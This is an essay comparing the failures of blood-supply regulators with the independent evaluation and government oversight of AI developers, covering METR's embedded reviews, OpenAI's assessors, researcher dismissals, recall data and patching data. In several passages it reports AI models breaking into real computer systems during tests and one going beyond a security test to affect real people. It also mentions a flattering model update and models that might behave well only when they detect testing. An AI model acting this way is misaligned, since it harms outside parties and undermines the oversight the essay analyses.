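An outsider needs the power to see the facts, publish them and compel a change to make an organisation adopt a known fix. Few overseers in the blood trade had all three powers, and some did not use the ones they had. Alfred Prince found live virus in Armour's samples but could neither publish his results nor order a change. Canada's Bureau of Biologics could compel the Red Cross to act but never asked it for a stock count. Harry Meyer of the FDA could see the facts and order a change but chose not to publish what he knew.

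Publication can sometimes lead to a change that nobody has the power to order, as it did when American doctors switched to heated concentrate. It works best when readers have an alternative. An AI developer's customers can often move to a rival, but many of the people a dangerous model might harm are not customers, so they cannot respond by switching.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

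Of the outsiders who have described examining Anthropic, the nonprofit evaluator METR has looked most closely. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

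This verdict was much less reassuring than "low" suggests, since a risk that is low because models are weak will not stay low as they improve. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, so the verdict became public only because the company allowed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions, but they had seen only what the company chose to put in its internal report.

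### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic has since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

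The team's first large report, three weeks later, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

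Anthropic's reason is fair, because a report about risk shouldn't help competitors speed up their research. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any evidence on this subject, which leaves readers to trust METR's judgement. In METR's earlier pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where METR said so. METR now has better evidence because of its deeper access, but it can show the public less of it.

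The published conclusions were still useful. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. From one of the private figures, METR calculated that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic's public wording was accurate as a best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate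 was to two.

Having to show evidence to an outsider can also improve a company's own checks. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which was discovered without METR ordering anything or reading the transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

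### Whether METR is independent enough

When Dario Amodei promised in September to embed evaluators at Anthropic, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that the evaluator METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from this work.

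The objection about authority is stronger than the one about social ties. Bank supervisors and METR can both inspect firms, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away, and they can call on a government agency that issues binding orders. METR can, within limits, publish what it finds, while bank supervisors' reports are usually confidential. METR's social ties to AI companies are a weakness, but its criticism of the August report shows that they have not made it a mouthpiece for those companies. There may also be few people who understand these models well and have no friends at the companies that build them.

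In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing independently of it, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. If Cotra is right, heavy redaction not only hides the details of a particular finding but also slows agreement on standards that a regulator could later enforce.

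### The terms for OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI also pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Their terms differ considerably from one another and from METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it may examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
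| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run and the monitoring records for it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | The same, and staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof |
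| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | The same, and no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | It will publish some findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who writes as thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

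Access to staff is one of the main gaps. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

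The restriction on Transluce is more serious, because it means the public will learn least about models at the stage where the worst known incident began. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but may publish results only about released models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

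Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, according to an October 2025 announcement by Delaware's attorney general. However, the committee is part of the organisation it oversees and decides for itself what to make public.

Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI was in dispute within three weeks. Apollo had planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, and its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), listed four areas of work, from training to internal use. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI now took the assignment to mean "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI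 Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI had promised access only to "selected" models and data for the first stage, so it could choose to share very little. Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits on its work, which is why the public knows about the disagreement, but that right did not get Apollo the access it wanted.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees usually know more than external evaluators do. They can see a missing filter or an ignored warning months before an evaluator asks about it, but they risk their jobs if they tell anyone outside the company.

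Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported the company's explanation that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) added on 2 October that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

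*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes a letter in which the researchers gave their own account to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that the stated reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the three were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

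Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee could break a reasonable rule protecting company secrets while trying to help an investigator. Even if OpenAI did not intend to warn its staff, an employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong will probably tell METR less. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing a list of what staff may tell an assessor without asking permission.

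California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to METR, an outside evaluator. An employee who takes a document to the Attorney General may therefore have much better protection than one who shows it to an evaluator working in the same office. The law also does not clearly cover someone who has noticed a weak test but cannot yet identify a particular danger. A simple improvement would be to protect any disclosure to an evaluator the company has let in, provided the evaluator is required to keep trade secrets confidential.

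Protecting employees helps make the facts public, but someone else still has to act on them. The Paris blood centre kept distributing contaminated stock despite Helen Lee's public objections.

### What governments can do

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before and after release. In August 2026 it published an account of a security test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected and the model's usual security safeguards were off, so the result does not show how often the public version would do this. The institute published bad news about a leading model, including its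 own part in the incident, but it cannot order a developer to fix anything.

The American government can make an AI developer act. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, 19 days later. By contrast, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o within a day when customers complained about losing it. A government willing to use its powers can evidently overcome the commercial pressure to keep a popular model on sale.

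In the same episode, the government had the power to compel but had not published a standard, so customers could not tell whether the danger had gone by 1 July or whether a rival's model posed the same one. The government could have published the kind of test it used and the result it required without revealing the details of any weakness. Without a standard, officials could also use the power to favour one company or punish another, and nobody could easily prove it.

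Compared by the three powers, the overseers look like this:

| Overseer | Can it see? | Can it publish? | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Much of what staff can see | Its conclusions, but not all its evidence | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected parts | With more restrictions | No |
| Employees | Most of all | Little, with legal protection only for some reports | No |
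| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers supply | Yes | No |
| US federal government | Models that developers submit | Yes, but it has released little | Yes, through export controls |
| California's Attorney General | By subpoena | Mainly in court filings | Only through the courts |
| European Commission | By formal demand | Yes, except for trade secrets | Yes |

On paper, the European Commission comes closest to having all three, but its power to fine these developers is only a few months old. In the United States, the people who know most cannot compel developers to act, and the government has not explained how it uses its power to do so.

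Publication and private persuasion have some effect. In May, METR (2026) issued an updated review of an earlier Anthropic Risk Report because it expected the company to revise the text. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after the summer's incidents. But those companies could choose how much to slow and for how long.

### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

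Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes giving the government clearer legal power, including the authority to block risky training. It also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

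The waiting period of 60 days or more would give evaluators time to find a problem before the model is used to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter one on its own. EconoTimes reported in December that the company would wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research, and had put off its next large training run until at least January 2027. The shorter wait is roughly what one would expect from a company that fears falling behind by waiting alone.

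David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that takes in $500 million. Anthropic's earlier conduct also gives the charge some support. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a leaked bill the company drafted would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

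But a rule can be right even if it benefits the company that proposes it. Some of the German manufacturers that asked for compulsory virus inactivation probably stood to gain from it, but patients would have been safer if the regulator had agreed. A better way to judge Amodei's plan is by whether it binds Anthropic as strictly as anyone else and exempts small developers with less dangerous models. Lawmakers could also adopt the plan's tests and waiting period without letting Anthropic write the details.

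### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested instead that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reported that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

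A model's perplexity on a passage is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*), where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity. The measure takes little compute and gives a single number, so developers could compare models without agreeing on a long list of tests.

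Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity is a poor measure because it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily manipulate it, and using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing programs or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

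Anthropic is a competitor and may prefer a measure that suits its own models, but the criticism is convincing. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a dangerous model, much as Armour's 30-hour concentrate satisfied the Canadian directive. Perplexity might serve as one warning sign among several. Somebody would also have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate before a limit was raised, and developers would run into the antitrust problem if they decided that among themselves.

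### A date for each known safeguard

The Canadian changeover suggests four requirements for better oversight. The simplest is a deadline, which the Bureau of Biologics never set. A rule for AI could give developers, say, 60 days after a safeguard passes the tests for a known fix to run it on every service that needs it. After that, they would have to restrict any service still without the safeguard until it was running there.

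No present arrangement requires all developers to deploy a known fix by a deadline, though the European Commission could set a deadline for an individual developer. The evaluators' contracts set dates for their own work but not for fixing the problems they find. Amodei's waiting period would stop a developer from going ahead for a fixed time, but the developer could let that time pass without adding a safeguard.

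The main argument against a deadline is that it encourages hasty work and could produce many filters as crude as Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5. But Anthropic improved that filter within weeks while the model was in use, so a crude safeguard may be an acceptable start. The argument is much stronger where no adequate safeguard exists. If Cotra is right that nobody can yet measure whether a model would undermine human control, a deadline for preventing such behavior would mostly produce false assurances. In such cases, the law could instead set a deadline for publishing evidence.

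### Regular reports of what is running

An AI developer's equivalent of a stock count would be a monthly table with a row for each service, including internal tools and contractors' platforms, and a column for each safeguard. Each cell would give the share of the service's exchanges that the safeguard had checked.

The figures would have to come from the system's logs. Anthropic believed that its biological classifiers covered its human feedback platforms, so a signed statement would have repeated the mistake. A table based on the logs would have shown an average of about 12 million exchanges a month on those platforms, none of them checked.

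Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to a regular count of the safeguards running on every service. It has a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use and blocks dangerous actions, but it does not provide such a count. State laws require summaries of the risks from internal use, but these need not show where each safeguard is running. The METR team at Anthropic could probably collect the figures, but its role is to investigate particular questions, and its six members cannot audit everything.

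Such a table could show attackers where to look, which is a good reason not to publish all of it at once. A regulator and the embedded evaluators could receive the full version immediately, and the public could see it after the developer had closed the gaps. A company that can bill customers for each request should be able to count how many of those requests its filter checked, though developers may object to the work.

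### Deciding in advance who pays

The Red Cross waited a year to learn who would pay for its unused concentrate. AI developers normally pay for the computing their safeguards use, but it is not obvious who should bear the cost of withdrawing a model. When Anthropic's two models became unavailable in June, customers who had built products on them faced losses, and no published federal rule assigned those losses to anyone.

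Contracts could settle this beforehand by promising a refund, a safer replacement and help switching whenever a model has to be withdrawn for safety reasons. Some evaluators' arrangements already deal with a smaller cost, that of the evaluation itself. OpenAI provides the computing and equipment for Transluce's pilot, and Transluce accepts no payment, so neither has to argue about money when the findings are bad. In describing their proposals, neither Amodei nor OpenAI has said who would pay when the government blocks a model.

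If the public compensated developers for withdrawing dangerous models, they would have less reason to avoid building them. This is a strong argument for making the developer pay, and it is compatible with deciding early. The case is weaker when the government turns out to be wrong. A company that loses billions because of a mistaken order has a fair complaint, and officials who never bear the cost of their mistakes may give too many such orders. One solution would be for the developer to pay at first and recover its losses if an independent review found that the order had no reasonable basis.

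### Separate judgements by separate bodies

Each body responsible for AI safety should record its own decision and reasons, even when another body has already reached a conclusion. This would avoid the kind of confusion that arose over who had decided not to recall Connaught's contaminated batch.

METR best meets the requirement for independent judgement, since it has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating while publicly disputing the reasons for it. The UK institute also reaches its own conclusions. Goodfire is less independent because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a contractor. The American government may well make independent judgements too, but outsiders cannot check this unless it publishes its reasons.

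Letting more bodies block a model also leads to more mistaken refusals. Suppose that three bodies can each block a model, and that each wrongly blocks a safe one 10 percent of the time and misses a dangerous one 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one of them will block a safe model 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, of the time, and all three will miss a dangerous one 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, of the time. That is a good tradeoff for a model that might cause a catastrophe, but probably not for one that might occasionally give bad advice, where a single regulator with a right of appeal would do less damage.

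The errors will not be independent if all three bodies rely on the same evidence from the developer. In the extreme case they would all be wrong together, and the chance of missing the danger would still be 30 percent. At least one of them therefore has to run its own tests, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5, and needs a legal right of access to the model so that the developer cannot end the testing if it dislikes the results.

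## Whether one disaster supports a general claim about firms

Deadlines, monthly tables and outside evaluators are worth the trouble only if AI developers would otherwise put off known fixes. The blood record suggests that they would, by an argument with three premises:

1. Leftover stock, extra cost, vague rules, powerless victims and fear of rivals delayed the change to heated concentrate.
2. These causes affect firms in general.
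3. AI developers face them too.

Therefore AI developers will tend to delay known fixes.

The second premise is the weakest, because it generalizes from one disaster to every industry. Stronger pressures, such as customers who want the safeguard or employees who threaten to leave, can also outweigh a cause of delay. So if all three premises are true, developers will delay more than they would without these causes, but it doesn't follow that they will delay often or for long.

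### Inquiries start from failures

Judge-led inquiries investigate only the product changes that went wrong. If 80 percent of firms replacing a product had old stock left over, and the stock had no effect on their timing, an inquiry into ten late changes would still find leftover stock in about eight of them. To show that leftover stock causes delay, a researcher has to include firms that changed on time and firms that had no leftover stock.

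Inquiries follow deaths, so a firm that delays a fix escapes attention if the danger never materialises. Studying only disasters therefore makes delay look deadlier than it usually is, and may also make it look rarer.

Krever's comparison of countries in *International Responses to the Risk of HIV in the Blood Supply* is a partial answer because it includes Australia, which changed within four months. But those countries faced the same virus at the same time and often bought from the same companies, so they are not independent cases. Records of thousands of recalls and software flaws are a better test of a general claim about firms.

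### How long recalls take

Firms often recall dangerous products without being ordered to. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in December 2025 that manufacturers had recalled 3,934 medical devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all voluntarily. The FDA can order a recall but rarely does. Its oversight may still have pushed companies to act, however, and the total leaves out devices that companies should have recalled but didn't.

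Recall decisions take time. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls by 92 publicly traded medical product firms between 2002 and 2013, measuring the days from when a firm first learned of a defect to when it began the recall. According to Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*, boards with female members announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a reduction of 35 percent. These figures imply that all-male boards took about 80 days and the others about 52.

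The Canadian Red Cross kept distributing unheated concentrate for 47 days after the date Krever thought it should have stopped. That delay was ordinary compared with those of these firms, although the firms' figure includes the time spent finding out what was wrong, which the Red Cross already knew.

Firms under the same regulator differed by weeks in how soon they began serious recalls, and the differences between their boards suggest that delay depends partly on who decides. Wowak and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, so fixed differences between firms can't explain their results. When the share of women on a board rose by one standard deviation, the firm began its most serious recalls 16 days sooner. It also made about 30 percent more recalls for minor defects, or three more over the whole period. Something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a new chief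 executive may have both appointed women and taken defects more seriously.

Firms differ even more in how promptly they report harm. American device manufacturers have 30 days to tell the FDA about a malfunction, injury or death that may involve their product. BMJ Group's *Over 1.2 million medical device side-effect reports not submitted within legal timeframe* describes an analysis of 4.43 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71 percent on time and about 13.5 percent late, and two thirds of the late reports took more than six months. The 1.2 million in the title also includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

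Manufacturers reported 7 percent of deaths, 13 percent of injuries and 14 percent of malfunctions late, so they seem to have given some priority to the worst harm. But among reports with valid dates, they filed 22.4 percent of those for high-risk devices late, compared with 6.9 percent for low-risk ones. Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. This pattern suggests that a clear deadline works for most reports and that a few firms account for much of the lateness, though those three may have sold the most devices. An inquiry into one of those firms would be a poor guide to how the others behave.

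### What makes a firm wait

The wish to sell leftover stock is one form of a more general incentive to protect future sales. *Before It's Too Late* tests a mathematical model of a manufacturer's decisions against data from the car industry. A profit-maximising firm considers delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, when publicity would badly hurt sales, or when the product earns a high margin relative to the cost of recalling it. A defect noticed early threatens sales that the firm has yet to make. An AI developer that finds a fault soon after launching a model also has future sales at risk, even though it holds no unsold stock.

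In the model, a firm that would consider delay also investigates less, and even less when the defect looks likely to require a recall. The car data are consistent with this, but they can't show that managers consciously reason this way. Holden Karnofsky described a similar pressure at Anthropic under its old commitment to pause.

Car makers also seem to wait for one another. *Hiding in the Herd* analyses 3,117 car recalls over 48 years with a statistical method that estimates how far one event makes others more likely, and it places 73 percent of the recalls in clusters. On average, a cluster lasts 34 days, and 7.6 more recalls follow the first. The stock market penalty for the first recall is as much as 67 percent larger than for those that follow, and it grows with the time since the last cluster ended. Some clustering may have another cause, such as a faulty part from a shared supplier.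 The incentive to avoid going first also explains waits of weeks better than waits of years, because a new cluster can form after only 16 days without a recall.

*Product Recalls and New Product Development* estimates that a single recall delays a medical device maker's own new products by up to 43 days, costing it more than $10 million in revenue, while competitors' new products arrive sooner. If AI developers are similar, taking engineers off the next model to repair the current one could cost more than the computing needed for the repair.

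Competition can cause problems when rules are vague. Wowak, Ball and Shah studied 939 drug recalls by 64 firms from 2002 to 2014. They linked competition to more recalls, according to Notre Dame, but also suspected that generic drug makers were underreporting recalls the rules left to their discretion.

Factors other than money also influence managers' decisions to recall products. In *The decision to recall*, Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) ran an experiment with 167 managers at a large medical device firm and repeated it with 614 people recruited online. Participants were less likely to recall a product if a physician could spot the defect before using it, and more likely if they understood the defect's root cause. In a further experiment with 372 people, expected harm to patients explained why detectable defects led to fewer recalls better than the expected cost of the recall did. The FDA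 does not clearly specify how to weigh such considerations, so managers often rely on their own judgement.

Both results are discouraging for AI. Developers often can't explain why a model misbehaves, and they routinely tell users to check its answers. A manager who doesn't know what causes the mistakes and thinks users will catch them has two reasons to wait, even without being greedy.

The recall records still miss any defect that a firm managed to hide. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* uses a model to compare the American regulator, which announces its investigations, with the British one, which doesn't. It finds that a manufacturer has an incentive to conceal defects under either policy. The model can't show how often firms act on that incentive, but if any do, true delays are longer than the recall data suggest.

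### Flaws that stay open after a patch exists

Security patches avoid this problem because scanning software records a flaw whether or not anyone has fixed it. The best data cover flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as already used by attackers. A patch for one of these flaws is close to a known fix, since the danger is real and the patch is usually free, though installing it can interrupt a service.

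CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports the results of Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, adds figures from Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with data:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38 percent | 26 percent |
| Median time to fix a flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |
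| Copies of a flaw still open after 28 days | 27 percent | 35 percent |
| Listed flaws facing the median organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Copies of listed flaws in Qualys's data | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

Organisations partly fixed another 58 percent of the flaws and did nothing about 16 percent, according to Blizine (2026). Abbasi also reports a median of only nine days to fix a flaw, the same as before. That figure probably refers to individual copies of a flaw, while the 43 days is the time an organisation takes to fix every copy. About 9 percent of copies had no prospect of repair.

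Abbasi blames the workload. Organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than ever before, but the number of copies had grown by 78 percent in a year. Qualys has an interest in concluding that people can't keep up, because it sells software that automates this work, but the counts support that conclusion.

These organisations were slow even though they had no old stock to use up and an attack would have hurt them as well as their customers. So delay is more general than the second premise implies, and it depends less on the causes found in the blood trade. In software, a shortage of skilled people may matter more than any of those causes, though it played a small part in the Canadian case.

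Open-source programs, which anyone may use and change, give more evidence that fixes can be slow even when few people stand to profit from waiting. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic has been using Mythos Preview to search for flaws. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 1,596 of them to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6 percent, according to the company's figures quoted by Openwall (2026). Of the 530 most serious, the projects had patched 75, or 14 percent. These percentages are low partly because many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic notes that the industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. But AI had also found flaws faster than people could repair them, and a report quoted on longform.social describes maintainers so short of time that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

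Outside pressure may shorten the delay. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that public disclosure made software vendors 137 percent more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the data, from 2001 to 2003, and questioned whether publicity hurries vendors. A simple plot can mislead, because vendors patch severe flaws faster and researchers may be more careful to keep those flaws private. The 29-day estimate is therefore better evidence, but the software industry has changed a great deal since then.

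Together, the recall and patching records show that organisations apply many known fixes within a month or two but leave a minority undone for much longer. This supports a narrower forecast than "AI developers will tend to delay". The record of AI developers so far includes both quick fixes and long delays. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in about two days, while Anthropic left a filter off for eleven months.

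### Delay without shareholders

The Canadian Red Cross delayed without a profit motive, and the behaviour of American blood banks is also hard to explain with a theory that depends on profit. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that donated blood was safer than purchased blood, partly because paid donors have a reason to lie about illness. On that view, non-profit blood banks should have been more careful than companies. But after the warnings of 1982, Alpha and the other plasma companies began questioning donors, while most blood banks refused.

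In *The emergence of HIV in the U.S. blood supply*, the sociologist Kieran Healy asks why organisations with the same information reacted so differently. The information was too ambiguous to settle what to do. Healy uses the idea of a "negotiated information order", in which organisations and the people they deal with work out what evidence is good enough to act on. Blood banks depended on volunteer donors, while the companies depended on haemophilia patients and their doctors, so each was quicker to see the danger that mattered to the people it relied on.

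The idea that firms respond to those they depend on explains more than the profit theory does. The Red Cross relied on volunteers for blood and on the provinces for money, while Canadian patients had no other supplier. It worried about offending the Canadian Blood Committee and was slow to meet the patients' demands. Cutter stopped selling unheated concentrate in Britain once doctors there turned against it but kept selling it in Asia, where doctors knew less. Customers can influence a firm this way only if they know about the danger and can switch suppliers.

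However, a difference in risk could explain part of the contrast. A single transfusion was much less likely to carry HIV than a large pool of plasma, so blood banks had less reason to hurry, whoever they depended on. Healy's account is also easier to apply after an event than before it, because every organisation depends on several groups and a historian can always pick the one that fits the outcome.

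AI developers depend on paying customers, investors, suppliers of computing and a small number of researchers. This dependence suggests that they will quickly add safeguards that these groups want and be slower to add ones that mainly protect outsiders, unless a government or the researchers insist. It also means that a developer's legal form offers little reassurance. A foundation controls OpenAI, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit, but both companies still need customers and money.

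### Model weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. A vial of concentrate was eventually used up or expired, but weights don't wear out, and anyone who has them can copy them.

For models that users download, delay is more likely and may be permanent. The developer can publish a safer version, but each user has to decide to install it, and the patching record shows that people are slow to install fixes even for flaws that endanger them. The users whose updates matter most are those who downloaded a model to misuse it, and they have no reason to install a safeguard and can often train the existing ones out.

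Published weights also make it easier for companies that run their own models to excuse a missing filter, even though they can change those models in hours. They can point to a rival's unfiltered model, because nobody can add a filter to the copies already in circulation.

A careful developer could be slower to release weights if it cannot correct a mistake afterward. It should ask for more evidence before release, and a delay at that stage protects people.

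### Safeguards with weaker evidence behind them

Few AI safeguards can be tested as directly as heat treatment was when laboratory experiments showed that it inactivated HIV. Classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons come closest, because testers can measure how many dangerous requests get through. Measures meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer are much harder to assess, since a model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

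Fewer measures therefore qualify as known fixes, and developers have fewer chances to delay one. Someone who blames a developer for leaving out an unproven safeguard is complaining about slow research instead. But weak evidence also makes it easier to justify waiting when a safeguard is good enough, and the developer often controls the models and records needed to show that it is. Another laboratory with a supply of virus could at least contradict Armour. On balance, this difference makes developers less likely to delay deploying safeguards but more likely to delay developing them.

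### Harm that arrives all at once

Pooled plasma had spread hepatitis for decades before it spread HIV, so there was warning of the danger. The worst harm from AI might come without smaller injuries first. If leaving out a safeguard creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, a developer has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without any evidence that it was wrong.

Organisations usually wait for evidence that somebody has been hurt, which makes delay more likely. In Abbasi's data for 2025, they had fixed only 12.1 percent of the copies of security flaws before CISA listed those flaws as used by attackers, down from 16.6 percent a year earlier. Organisations could not fix every flaw or know which ones attackers would choose, so the low rate is not simply due to neglect. AI developers have the same difficulty with dangers that so far exist only in experiments and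 forecasts.

Fear of a very large loss can also prompt action before any victims are known, as it did with Anthropic's biological classifiers and the blood restrictions over Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. In both cases, somebody had described the danger in detail and had a measure ready.

Some AI dangers may cause smaller incidents before they cause a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but it led to a lawsuit and calls for a stronger law. A model that could hide its intentions until it was able to do serious damage would cause no such incident beforehand, so developers would have to act on experimental evidence alone.
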